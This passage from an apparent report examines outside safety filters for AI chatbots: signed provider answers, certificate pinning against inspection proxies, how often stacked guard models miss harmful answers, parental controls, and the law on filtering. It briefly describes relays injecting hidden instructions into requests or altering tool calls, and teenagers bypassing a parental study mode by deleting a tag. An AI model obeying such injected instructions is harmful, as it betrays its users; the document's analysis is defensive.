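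The proof would still be useful. If an outside laboratory had tested a certain version of a filter, a parent's device could use the proof to confirm that the company was running that version.

### Answers signed by the provider

Another approach is for the provider to sign its answers, much as mail servers sign emails so that the recipient can detect changes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a system of this kind called sign-c. It protects the parts of an answer that trigger actions, such as tool calls:

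1. The provider's server picks out these parts and puts them into a standard format.
2. It signs them with a private key that only the provider has.
3. The relay forwards the answer and the signature. It can still read the text.
4. A small program on the user's device puts the received parts into the same format and checks them against the signature with the provider's public key.
5. If the check fails, the agent never receives the instruction. The program also rejects answers without a signature if the provider normally signs them, so a relay can't get around the check by removing it.

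Honest relays often rearrange the technical data around an answer, for example when they convert it for another program. A signature over all of this data would cause many answers from honest relays to be rejected, so the sign-c signature scheme covers only what affects the agent's actions. In tests on widely used relay software, it rejected every altered answer and none from honest relays. It made answers 0.0167% slower, or less than 2 milliseconds for a ten-second answer.

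sign-c wouldn't protect the person who asked about password managers, because its signature doesn't cover ordinary text. It also needs the provider's cooperation. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signs tool calls. According to Airia's *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, OpenAI doesn't sign its API's answers, and Anthropic signs only the model's reasoning, not the text or the tool calls.

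A signature on the answer also doesn't prove that the model received the question the user sent. If a relay adds hidden instructions to the question, the model's answer is still genuine and its signature is still valid. sign-c has the program on the user's device sign the request too, so the provider can detect changes. Neither signature prevents a relay from copying what it reads.

### What a signature does to a protective edit

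To protect ordinary chat, a provider would have to sign the whole text of the answer. The signature would expose every edit, including those a parent wants. If a filter removed a calorie target from an answer to a teenager with an eating disorder, the signature check on the teenager's device would fail, just as it would if the filter had inserted an advertisement, because a signature shows only that the text has changed.

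How much this matters depends on what the filter does:

| Action | Result of a check on the user's device |
|---|---|
| Block | No answer to check; if the filter sends a substitute, the check fails |
| Redact | The check fails |
| Annotate or refer | The check succeeds if the note is separate from the answer, and fails if the filter writes the note into it |
| Alert | The check succeeds, and the user doesn't learn of the alert from it |

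A filter that adds separate notes needs almost no changes to work with signed answers. It could show a warning or a helpline number in a box beside the answer, and the user could still verify that the answer came from the model. The harmful text stays visible, though, which may be acceptable for a doubtful medical claim but isn't for suicide instructions.

A filter on the user's device can check the signature before editing the answer, which confirms that it received the original. The parent then has to trust only the filter, not everyone between the device and the provider. A relay or a network proxy edits the answer before it reaches the device, so the device can't distinguish those edits from tampering by someone else.

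Signed answers would also make secret edits such as Canopy's harder, because the teenager would see a failed check if the device displayed one. Some parents may not want the teenager to see it, because a teenager who notices the filter may look for a way around it. But any exception that hid Canopy's edits from the check could also hide a dishonest company's, so a filter has to disclose that it changed an answer if users are to be able to verify it.

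### Signed records of permitted edits

Instead of choosing between protective edits and signatures, a filter could keep a record of what it changed and sign that record itself. Wu and colleagues argue that a relay's records should separate the provider's output from later changes, and they cite a proposed system that can record such changes. AEGIS and sign-c don't include a safety filter, but a version for one could work roughly like this:

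1. The provider signs each paragraph of the answer separately, together with its position and a fingerprint of the question.
2. The filter removes a harmful paragraph and puts a message from a fixed list in its place, such as "Diet advice removed" or a helpline number.
3. The filter signs a record of which paragraph it removed, under which rule and with which version of its software.
4. The user's device checks the provider's signature on every remaining paragraph and confirms that each inserted message is on the list.

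This would catch the swapped password manager, because the altered paragraph would no longer match the provider's signature and the fake product's name wouldn't be on the list. It would also suit chatbots that show their answers gradually, because the device could check each paragraph as it arrived. A signature over the whole answer can't be checked until the answer is complete.

The drawback is that the filter could no longer rewrite text freely. It could insert a stock reply like Canopy's, but it couldn't have a language model write a gentler version of the answer, because the device couldn't distinguish that version from an advertisement.

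A dishonest filter could still mislead people by what it removed. It could delete a paragraph that warned about a product and record the deleted text as diet advice. The user can't check this without seeing the removed text, which would defeat the purpose of removing it. A parent could look up the original in the child's account if the provider had saved it there. An auditor could check the originals for a random sample of edits and use the signatures to tell whether they were genuine. However, someone would have to keep those private conversations until the audit.

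## What happens when a filter meets the provider's own safety measures?

Signed answers would let a provider and an outside filter work together, but most filters and providers don't coordinate now, and each can interfere with the other. In early September 2024, companies that inspect their network traffic found that the ChatGPT app on their Macs had stopped opening because a security check OpenAI had added to the app rejected their inspection proxies.

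### Certificate pinning

Browsers accept an inspection proxy once someone has installed its root certificate on the device. Certificate pinning adds a stricter check. In ChatGPT's Mac app, it works roughly like this:

1. The server presents its certificate, and the app checks, as a browser would, that a trusted root certificate vouches for it.
2. The app calculates a fingerprint of the root certificate's public key.
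3. It compares this fingerprint with a list that OpenAI has built into the app.
4. If the fingerprint isn't on the list, the app shows an error message and doesn't start.

An inspection proxy passes the first step but fails the third unless OpenAI has put its root certificate on the list.

OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes pinning as an extra safeguard against attackers with a valid certificate. On the Lenovo laptops with Superfish, for example, an app with pinning would have rejected any certificate signed with the shared key. The drawback is that pinning blocks an employer's proxy as well as an attacker's.

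### The companies that OpenAI let in

For a time, OpenAI made exceptions. The security company Lumia took the Mac app apart and found several certificates on the app's list that Macs don't normally trust. Lumia's *OpenAI Limits Data Inspection for (Most) Organizations* (2025) traces five to their owners and leaves three unidentified.

| Owner of the certificate | Added | Removed or expired |
|---|---|---|
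| Cloudflare | 3 September 2024 | 2 February 2025 |
| Zscaler | 6 September 2024 | 18 February 2026 |
| Wellpoint | 14 March 2025 | By 23 April 2026 |
| Walmart | 10 June 2025 | 20 November 2025 |
| Lowe's | 20 June 2025 | 18 February 2026 |

Cloudflare and Zscaler sell inspection to many companies, while the other three certificates belonged to individual firms. Lumia sells AI monitoring, so pinning is bad for its business. OpenAI never published the list, but other sources support much of Lumia's account. In *Sudden certificate issues in ChatGPT macOS desktop app*, on OpenAI's forum, users reported that the trouble began with the version Lumia dates to 3 September. The next version worked with Zscaler's inspection but not with Palo Alto's, and Netskope users still had errors in a later version.

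OpenAI's *Resolving Access Issues for ChatGPT Mac or iOS Apps* warned customers that the apps might stop working behind Cloudflare's inspection on Sunday 2 February, the day Lumia says Cloudflare's certificate expired. OpenAI's *ChatGPT MacOS app release notes* for 13 February 2026 announce the end of the pinning exceptions. Lumia's analysis is the only source for the names of the individual firms.

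A company that wasn't on the list could exempt OpenAI from inspection, have staff use the website instead of the app, or do without ChatGPT. Several forum users chose the exemption, but one wrote that their company prohibited this for security reasons. Lumia called it unfair that a few large firms could inspect the app's traffic when smaller ones couldn't, and argued that OpenAI should either drop pinning or stop making exceptions.

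OpenAI no longer accepts any outside certificate by default. Companies can now add their own certificates to the app's list on devices they manage centrally. This removes the special treatment for particular firms, but the instructions are for ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Families and small businesses on cheaper plans have no comparable documented option.

OpenAI offers employers a control that stops staff from using personal ChatGPT accounts on company laptops. The employer's proxy decrypts each request to add the approved workspace's ID, and ChatGPT then refuses access to any other workspace, so the control doesn't work in an app that rejects the proxy. The employer can block the apps altogether, because OpenAI gives them separate host names, but staff then can't use them for approved work either.

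Other AI products are easier to inspect. Anthropic documents an edition of Claude's desktop app for companies that reach the model through their own gateway or a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. This edition trusts the root certificates installed on the computer, so a company's inspection proxy normally works without extra setup. Anthropic's consumer app may behave differently. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has accepted company certificates for all its connections since version 0.129.0, according to *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (2026).

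An app that accepts a proxy can still send traffic around it. If a company assigns a fixed proxy to Anthropic's app and the proxy is unreachable, requests fail. If the company uses a script to choose the proxy and the app can't download the script, the app connects directly and its traffic isn't inspected. Anthropic advises companies that must ensure all traffic goes through the proxy to block direct connections at the firewall.

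### When an edit confuses the other side

Even a filter that can read the conversation may interfere with the provider's protections. OpenAI asks companies to make sure their web filters don't respond with "unexpected content", which a filter does when it swaps one answer for another. This request concerns technical errors, but four other conflicts involve the content of the conversation. The evidence for those four is mostly indirect.

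**A filter can remove a warning sign.** If a teenager writes that they haven't eaten since Tuesday and a filter blocks the message, OpenAI never receives it and can't count it as a sign of danger. This may matter a lot because ChatGPT's alerts to parents probably depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers at Common Sense Media's research institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

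Suppose OpenAI's system reacted after five worrying messages and a filter held back 80% of them. The teenager would have to write about 25 such messages before OpenAI received five. The threshold of five is invented, and the conflict between the filter and OpenAI's system is inferred from something the institute itself inferred. The harm is smaller if the filter itself alerts the parent.

A privacy filter that deletes a child's age from prompts could cause a similar problem. OpenAI uses stated age, along with conversation topics and usage patterns, to decide who gets its teen protections. In the institute's tests, though, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13, so deleting the age would have made little difference.

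**A filter can remove a helpline number.** If a teenager asks about overdoses, ChatGPT might refuse to give doses but provide a crisis number. A filter that reacts to the topic could replace the whole answer with a cheerful offer to talk about something else. This is an inference too, but it is plausible because an early version of HaloGuard judged answers mostly by the question. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made, and a filter could have hidden the ones it did make. The filter's maker can reduce the damage by putting a helpline number in every substitute message about self-harm.

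**The chatbot can continue from an answer the user never saw.** Suppose ChatGPT suggests an extreme diet to a teenager and ends with "Shall I plan the whole week?" An extension replaces the answer with Canopy's stock reply, "Let's keep it friendly. Want help with something else?" The teenager types "yes". ChatGPT's copy of the conversation still contains the original answer, so it may treat the "yes" as a request for the diet plan. The filter would then have to catch the harmful content again.

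It is well documented that an extension's edits don't reach the provider's server, but the misunderstanding is an inference. A relay that sends the earlier messages along with each new one, as many applications do, can avoid it by sending the edited version. An extension could leave offers out of its substitute message, or ask the user to start a new conversation.

**A filter can make many users look like one.** If 800 students reach ChatGPT through one school proxy, their requests may all come from the same IP address. A system that looks for automated abuse could mistake them for one person sending hundreds of messages an hour. The conflict is partly documented. Some parental-control apps filter through a VPN, and OpenAI suggests turning off the VPN as one of the first steps when ChatGPT's iPhone app reports "unusual activity". But OpenAI doesn't explain what triggers the error, and shared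 addresses are so common that its systems probably make some allowance for them. A relay that uses a single account for all its customers runs a greater risk, because they all lose access if the provider suspends that account.

A filter causes fewer of these conflicts if it leaves the conversation unchanged. For messages about self-harm, it could alert a parent and show a helpline beside the answer, and block only answers that contain dangerous instructions. OpenAI would still receive the warning signs, and the teenager would still see ChatGPT's own referral.

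### How many mistakes do two filters make together?

A family that adds an outside filter to ChatGPT usually ends up with two filters in a row. A harmless answer gets through only if neither filter blocks it, while a harmful answer gets through only if both miss it. If the provider wrongly blocks 2% of harmless answers and the outside filter wrongly blocks 5%, and their errors are independent, together they block:

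1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

This figure hardly depends on whether the errors are independent. It would be 5% if the outside filter blocked everything the provider blocked, and 7% if the two never blocked the same answer.

Whether the errors are independent matters much more for misses. Suppose the provider misses 10% of harmful answers and the outside filter misses 34.5%, Llama Guard 3's miss rate in Hu's test. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.10 × 0.345 = 3.45% of harmful answers. But some answers are hard for any filter to recognise. If the outside filter misses 80% of the harmful answers that the provider missed, 0.10 × 0.8 = 8% get through.

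| | Provider alone | Outside filter alone | Both, independent errors | Both, with four fifths of the provider's misses in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers missed | 10% | 34.5% | 3.45% | 8% |
| Harmful answers that get through, out of 1,000 | 100 | 345 | About 35 | 80 |

The provider's filter also leaves less harm for the outside filter to stop, while the outside filter still blocks nearly as many harmless answers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, and the provider's filter lets 10 of those through. The outside filter stops six or seven of the 10 if the two filters' errors are independent, but only two if the errors overlap as in the table. In both cases, it also blocks about 4,900 harmless answers that the provider had let through. That is about 750 harmless answers blocked for each harmful one stopped if the errors are independent, or about 2,450 if they overlap,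 compared with about 76 without the provider's filter.

### Do filters miss the same things?

The best measurements of this overlap come from filters for AI agents rather than chatbots. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of 174 word and pattern rules and four language models on actions an agent might take, such as deleting a database. These included 560 actions that a filter should block.

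Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, so the second model missed about half of what the first had missed. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the models, almost exactly what independent errors would produce.

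Yang also puts the overlap on a scale that makes it possible to compare filters with different miss rates. For two filters, the scale comes down to:

independence = ln(s) / ln(m)

Here m is the less accurate filter's overall miss rate, and s is the share of the more accurate filter's misses that the less accurate one also misses. The result is 0 if the less accurate filter misses all of them and 1 if the two filters' errors are independent. When Yang counted a request for human review as a miss, pairs of language models scored between 0.08 and 0.33, and pairs that combined rules with a model scored between 0.86 and 1.10.

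The example with four fifths in common scores 0.21, in the middle of the range for language models. If ChatGPT's own filter and an outside guard model overlapped as much as Yang's models did, together they would miss about 7% to 9% of harmful answers. If they overlapped only as much as rules and a model do, they would miss 3% to 4%.

A weak filter can therefore catch more of what the provider misses than a better filter that shares the provider's mistakes. Reddy and Reddy's word rules missed almost half of the harmful prompts in their test. If those misses were independent of the provider's, the combined miss rate would be about 5%, compared with 8% for the guard model in the example. But the harmful answers that get past ChatGPT's filter may be indirectly worded, and word rules handle indirect wording badly. Yang's rules missed 52.9% on one set of actions they hadn't been designed for.

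Choosing a guard model from a different company doesn't seem to help much. Yang found no clear advantage to pairing models from different companies once the records of which model had answered were reliable. Better accuracy doesn't necessarily help either. Adding a set of rules reduced the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules caught nothing that groups of three language models had missed.

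Chat filters may overlap more or less than this. Yang used prepared examples, and nobody adapted them to get past the filters. The results also can't show how much of the overlap occurs because some actions are hard to judge.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models on text for training AI, and its results suggest that the choice of model matters. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (kappa 0.60), but Llama Guard agreed much less with either of them (kappa 0.30 to 0.34). However, filters can disagree because one raises more false alarms, which does not reduce the cases that both miss. Hu found general models that erred in opposite directions, and a family that combined one of each would get all the false alarms of the stricter one.

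Parents would learn more from how often a filter misses harmful answers that ChatGPT let through than from the filter's score on a general test. The filter's maker could measure this by collecting such answers and testing the filter only on those.

### What providers offer parents and employers

Providers' own controls affect how much an outside filter can contribute. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents with a linked account can limit sensitive content and images, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, and turn off voice and memory, but they can't read any conversations. Trained reviewers check possible cases of self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI sends parents a notification, which only briefly describes the concern. OpenAI also notifies parents if it deactivates the linked account over conversations about violence.

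Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) announced that parents could see the topics their teenager had asked Meta AI about in the past week, such as school or mental health, including those it had declined to discuss. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* specifies that parents see at most ten topics at a time, and that the teenager can see them too.

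In October 2026, Meta extended these controls to its separate AI app, where parents can also choose a stricter content setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Later that month, it announced alerts about conversations with Meta AI and about teenagers who repeatedly search Facebook for self-harm content (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

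Employers get far more. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* introduced an interface that gives a company a time-stamped record of its staff's conversations, uploaded files and saved memories. The interface launched with eight connections to outside products that look for data leaks or gather records for legal cases.

| | ChatGPT, for parents | Meta AI, for parents | ChatGPT Enterprise, for employers |
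|---|---|---|---|
| Access to conversations | None | Up to ten topics from the past seven days | Full text, files and memories |
| Alerts | Self-harm, disordered eating, deactivation over violence | Self-harm and suicide | Outside tools can examine the record |
| Main limits | Quiet hours, single features, sensitive content | Time limits, breaks, stricter content setting | Approved workspaces only |

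An employer can read a private question about a breast lump that an employee asks in the company's workspace, but a parent can't read a 13-year-old's question about suicide. One reason for the difference is that a company owns the workspace and may have to keep records by law. Another is that a teenager may need privacy from a hostile parent. As a result, an outside tool for employers can often work with the provider's cooperation, while one for parents usually has to read the screen or intercept the traffic.

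Lumia points out that the employer's interface is available only on the expensive Enterprise plan. It also covers only the company's own workspace, so it can't show what staff write in a personal account or in another company's chatbot.

### What outside tools still add for parents

Providers mainly argue that they can protect teenagers without exposing their conversations. Their controls apply to the account on every phone and laptop, including in apps that outside filters can't read. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI promises to share only what parents or emergency services need to keep a teenager safe. It accepts that some alerts will be mistaken and considers this better than staying silent. Human review should remove many of the false alarms that an automatic outside filter would send straight to a parent. OpenAI also acknowledges that a determined user can get around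 its safeguards.

Common Sense Media called the controls a good starting point when OpenAI launched them in September 2025, but was much more critical a year later. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same tests before and after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some protections got worse after the launch, and teenagers could leave the study mode set by their parents by deleting a short tag from the message box. The institute is partly funded by AI companies whose products it evaluates. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the alerts, so its tests can't show whether OpenAI set the threshold badly or accepted some misses to spare families false alarms.

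The experts interviewed in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) want OpenAI to prove that it can be trusted before they accept such products. The makers of monitoring apps are more critical. In *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, BrightCanary complains that parents can't read the conversations, that alerts arrive late or not at all, and that a child can open another account. BrightCanary sells an alternative, and its claim that OpenAI relies only on the age users enter is out of date, because OpenAI now also estimates age from how people use ChatGPT. The complaint about other accounts is stronger. A teenager can also unlink the parent's account at any time, which notifies the parent but stops the settings and alerts.

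An outside tool can fill some of these gaps. It can cover several chatbots, as well as accounts the parent doesn't know about, and it can apply the family's own rules, such as those on swearing or religion. It can also react immediately, whereas OpenAI warns that its notifications aren't real-time monitoring. It can let parents read the conversations, which ChatGPT's controls don't allow.

A tool could also support the provider's controls instead of duplicating them. OpenAI tells companies how to block the version of ChatGPT that works without an account, so that staff must log in. A family filter in the browser could do the same and block chatbots the parent hasn't approved. The teenager would then use the linked account, where OpenAI receives the messages unedited and its alerts are most likely to work. Because those alerts failed on new accounts in the institute's tests, the filter would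 still need to send its own alerts about self-harm.

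## Is it lawful to filter an AI's answers without the provider's consent?

No court appears to have ruled on an outside filter for a chatbot. The closest American decisions concern a shopping assistant, social media tools and security software. They suggest that a filter running on the user's own device carries little risk under anti-hacking law. The risk is greater under contract law, and also under wiretap law if the filter sends conversations elsewhere.

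### The providers' terms

People accept a chatbot's terms of use when they open an account. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms prohibited users from extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms prohibited access by bots and scripts, except with an API key or the company's explicit permission.

Whether a filter breaks such terms depends on how it works. An extension that sends every answer to its maker's server extracts output automatically, in the ordinary sense of the words, while one that hides a paragraph on the user's screen arguably extracts nothing. Changing the text is probably less of a problem than collecting it, because both companies' terms give the user whatever rights the company has in the output.

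The provider's terms bind the account holder, but the filter's maker may never have accepted them. The most likely penalty is account closure, though the provider could also sue the maker for encouraging customers to break their contracts. Employers face less risk with ChatGPT because OpenAI publishes instructions for companies that inspect ChatGPT traffic.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Violations can be crimes, so developers may fear it more than a contract. EFF, an American digital-rights group, often discusses this risk with programmers, including some whose tools only let people use websites in new ways.

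The most important recent case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity its AI products weren't welcome, and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction against the assistant.

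On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. The user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

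This reasoning helps browser extensions and software on the device, which also rely on the user's browser or app to connect to the provider. An earlier California trial court ruling, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, helps them too. The court declined to apply the CFAA to an extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. A filter that reads a finished answer on the page similarly reads data the provider has already sent.

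Filters that reach the chatbot from their own servers are in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Mondaq recounts, the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke an outside company's access even though users had given the company their passwords. A service that logged in to a teenager's ChatGPT account from its own servers, and continued after OpenAI told it to stop, would look a lot like Power Ventures. A cloud inspection proxy falls somewhere in between, because it only forwards the user's own messages but its servers connect to the provider's.

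The Perplexity ruling also leaves contract claims open. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote where the court says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn over the CFAA, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

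The Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling covered only a preliminary injunction and the facts then before the court, so a different account of what Perplexity's servers do could change the outcome.

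### The clause that protects filter makers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post, also covers filters. Section 230(c)(2)(B) says that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" is liable for giving others "the technical means to restrict access" to certain material. The section, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, defines that material as whatever the provider or user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". One of the law's stated aims is to encourage filters that help parents restrict what their children see.

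The clause for filter makers does not require good faith, unlike the neighbouring clause, (c)(2)(A), which protects companies that remove material themselves. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied the filter makers' clause to security software that had blocked another company's programs. The court counted Kaspersky as an interactive computer service partly because its customers' software connected to its update servers. A filter that never contacted a server would be best for privacy, but it might therefore fall outside the clause. In practice, nearly all filters download updates.

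People often doubt that any part of Section 230, including this clause, covers text written by an AI chatbot. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, as saying that it won't be a defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) takes a middle position, under which the law would protect an AI company whose model only aggregates existing information, as a search engine does, but not one whose model fabricates something harmful.

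That debate is about clause (c)(1), which protects a company only for information that comes from someone else. It matters to OpenAI when somebody sues over ChatGPT's answers. The filter clause doesn't ask who or what wrote the material, so on a plain reading it covers a tool that blocks AI-generated text. No court seems to have confirmed this, and the clause fits some of the five actions much better than others:

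| Action | Does the filter clause fit? |
|---|---|
| Block | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Redact | Yes for removing text; probably not for the words a filter puts in its place |
| Annotate | Doubtful, because a note restricts nothing and is the filter maker's own statement |
| Refer | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Alert | Probably not, and the law expressly leaves wiretap rules untouched |

Courts also disagree about what counts as "otherwise objectionable". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, some courts accept whatever the filter's maker or user considers objectionable, while one trial court limited the phrase to potentially offensive material. Suicide instructions and explicit text would qualify under either reading. A school's filter may also withhold a finished history essay to prevent cheating, but the essay might not qualify under the narrower reading.

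In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit added an exception for anticompetitive blocking. Enigma, which makes security software, had accused its competitor Malwarebytes of blocking Enigma's programs to take its customers. The exception could matter for a company such as Securly, which offers schools its own chatbot and also filters ChatGPT and Gemini. Nothing suggests that Securly treats competitors unfairly, but if it blocked harmless answers from ChatGPT or Gemini to promote its own chatbot, it could lose the clause's protection.

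In the same case, Malwarebytes had called Enigma's software "malicious" and a "threat" (Goldman, 2023, *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*). The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that when a security company uses these words about a competitor, they could be a factual claim rather than an opinion, and therefore possibly false advertising. A company that sells both a filter and a chatbot should be careful about marking another company's answers as "dangerous".

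### What Zuckerman v. Meta left undecided

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned a browser extension, Unfollow Everything 2.0, that would let Facebook users empty their news feeds by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. Meta had threatened the developer of an earlier version. In May 2024, Zuckerman asked a federal court in California to declare in advance that the filter clause protected him from claims under Meta's terms and computer-access law, or else that the extension broke neither.

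Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case on 22 November 2024 without answering either question. The order, *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Corley, 2024), gives two main reasons. Zuckerman had written only an outline of the program, so nobody could know how the finished extension would interact with Facebook. Meta had also never contacted him about it, and its threats against other developers weren't enough to show that it would sue him.

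The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman can sue again. Zuckerman and Brickman (2025), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, describe it as an invitation to return with working code, but add that Meta makes such code hard to write. The Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page lists the lawsuit as concluded. A company that already sold a filter for ChatGPT and had received a threatening letter from OpenAI would have a much better chance of getting a ruling, but it would have to take the legal risk of selling the filter before knowing whether that was lawful.

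Even a complete victory might not have helped Zuckerman much. Goldman points out in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* that the lawsuit tried to turn protection from liability into something like a right of access, and that Facebook might still have been free to block the extension by technical means. Similarly, the clause may stop OpenAI from winning damages from a filter's maker, but nothing in its text requires OpenAI to let the filter work.

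### Who has to agree to the monitoring

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting electronic communications, but it makes an exception if one party to the conversation consents and the purpose isn't criminal or otherwise wrongful. Adults who install a filter for themselves have consented. Employees usually consent by accepting a clear monitoring policy. Consent covers only what the person agreed to, so a company that says its filter checks for unsafe links and then sells the conversations would probably exceed that consent.

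Children often haven't consented to interception themselves. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a case about recorded phone calls, a federal appeals court accepted that parents can consent on a child's behalf if they reasonably and in good faith believe that the interception is in the child's best interest. The argument seems stronger for a parent who starts monitoring after signs of self-harm than for one who has software read everything for years, but courts haven't settled the limit.

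About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require every party's consent to intercept a communication. With a chatbot, it isn't clear who the other party is. If it is OpenAI, a filter that reads messages in transit without OpenAI's consent might break California's law even when the user wants the filter. If the user counts as the only party because the other side is a machine, the user's consent may be enough. California lets victims claim $5,000 per violation, so the operator of a filter with many customers could face a very large claim.

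A filter's maker can reduce the risk by never receiving the text. In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a man sued the maker of WebWatcher, a monitoring program that a woman's husband had used to read her messages with him. An appeals court let the claim proceed because the company's servers had allegedly received the messages as people sent them. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a similar claim proceed because Google could use recorded customer-service calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. Other judges have treated such companies as tools of the clients that hired them. Under the stricter *Ambriz* test, a filter maker that reserves the right to train its classifier on conversations takes more risk than one whose software works entirely on the user's device.

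In Europe, whether filtering is lawful depends first on the reason for reading the text. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's privacy. Processing data about health, sexuality or religion, which people often discuss with chatbots, requires an additional justification. The regulation exempts purely household activities, which may include a parent reading a child's messages, but this exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the filter.

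Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse. They usually claim a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, which makes it easier to justify blocking a prompt than storing it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. It held that the national courts should have asked whether the employer had warned him beforehand, how much it had read, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. National law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, the works council, which represents employees, has a say in any technology that can monitor staff.

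### What internet providers may block

The European Union's open-internet rules (Regulation 2015/2120) bar internet providers from blocking, slowing down or altering particular content or services. There are exceptions for legal obligations, network security and congestion, but not for parental controls, and customers can't simply waive their rights by contract. Under the regulators' guidelines, the rules don't cover restrictions that users set on their own devices, so a filter on a child's phone is legally safer than one in the internet provider's network, even if the parent asked for both. After voting to leave the EU, Britain removed this doubt with the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets internet providers restrict access for child protection or other purposes if their terms with the customer allow it.

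The United States has no federal ban on internet providers blocking lawful content. In January 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the Federal Communications Commission had no authority to impose its net-neutrality rules, and the groups that had defended the rules later decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. California and some other states, however, have laws against such blocking. A filter that customers switch on themselves is easier to defend under these laws than one that an internet provider imposes on everyone. Section 230 also protects internet providers that block objectionable material in good faith, and it requires them to tell new customers that parental controls are available.

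### Who answers for a filter's mistakes

If a teenager discusses suicide with a chatbot, the filter doesn't react, and the teenager dies, the family could sue the AI provider, the filter's maker or both.

The provider can't count on Section 230. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, didn't raise it as a defence in a lawsuit over harm to a user, and a legal expert told Fortune (2025) that this amounts to an admission that it probably wouldn't work. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claims over her son's suicide to proceed against the company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide the question in that case. An outside filter probably wouldn't excuse a provider whose chatbot had encouraged a suicide, though the provider might argue that the filter's maker shared the blame.

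The filter's maker has better defences. The chatbot's answer came from someone else, so clause (c)(1) might protect the maker from claims that it should have removed the answer. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim that a website had failed to adopt basic safety measures. The family would also have to prove that the maker owed the teenager a duty of care and that an alert would have prevented the death. The second point is hard to prove because a parent might not have read the alert.

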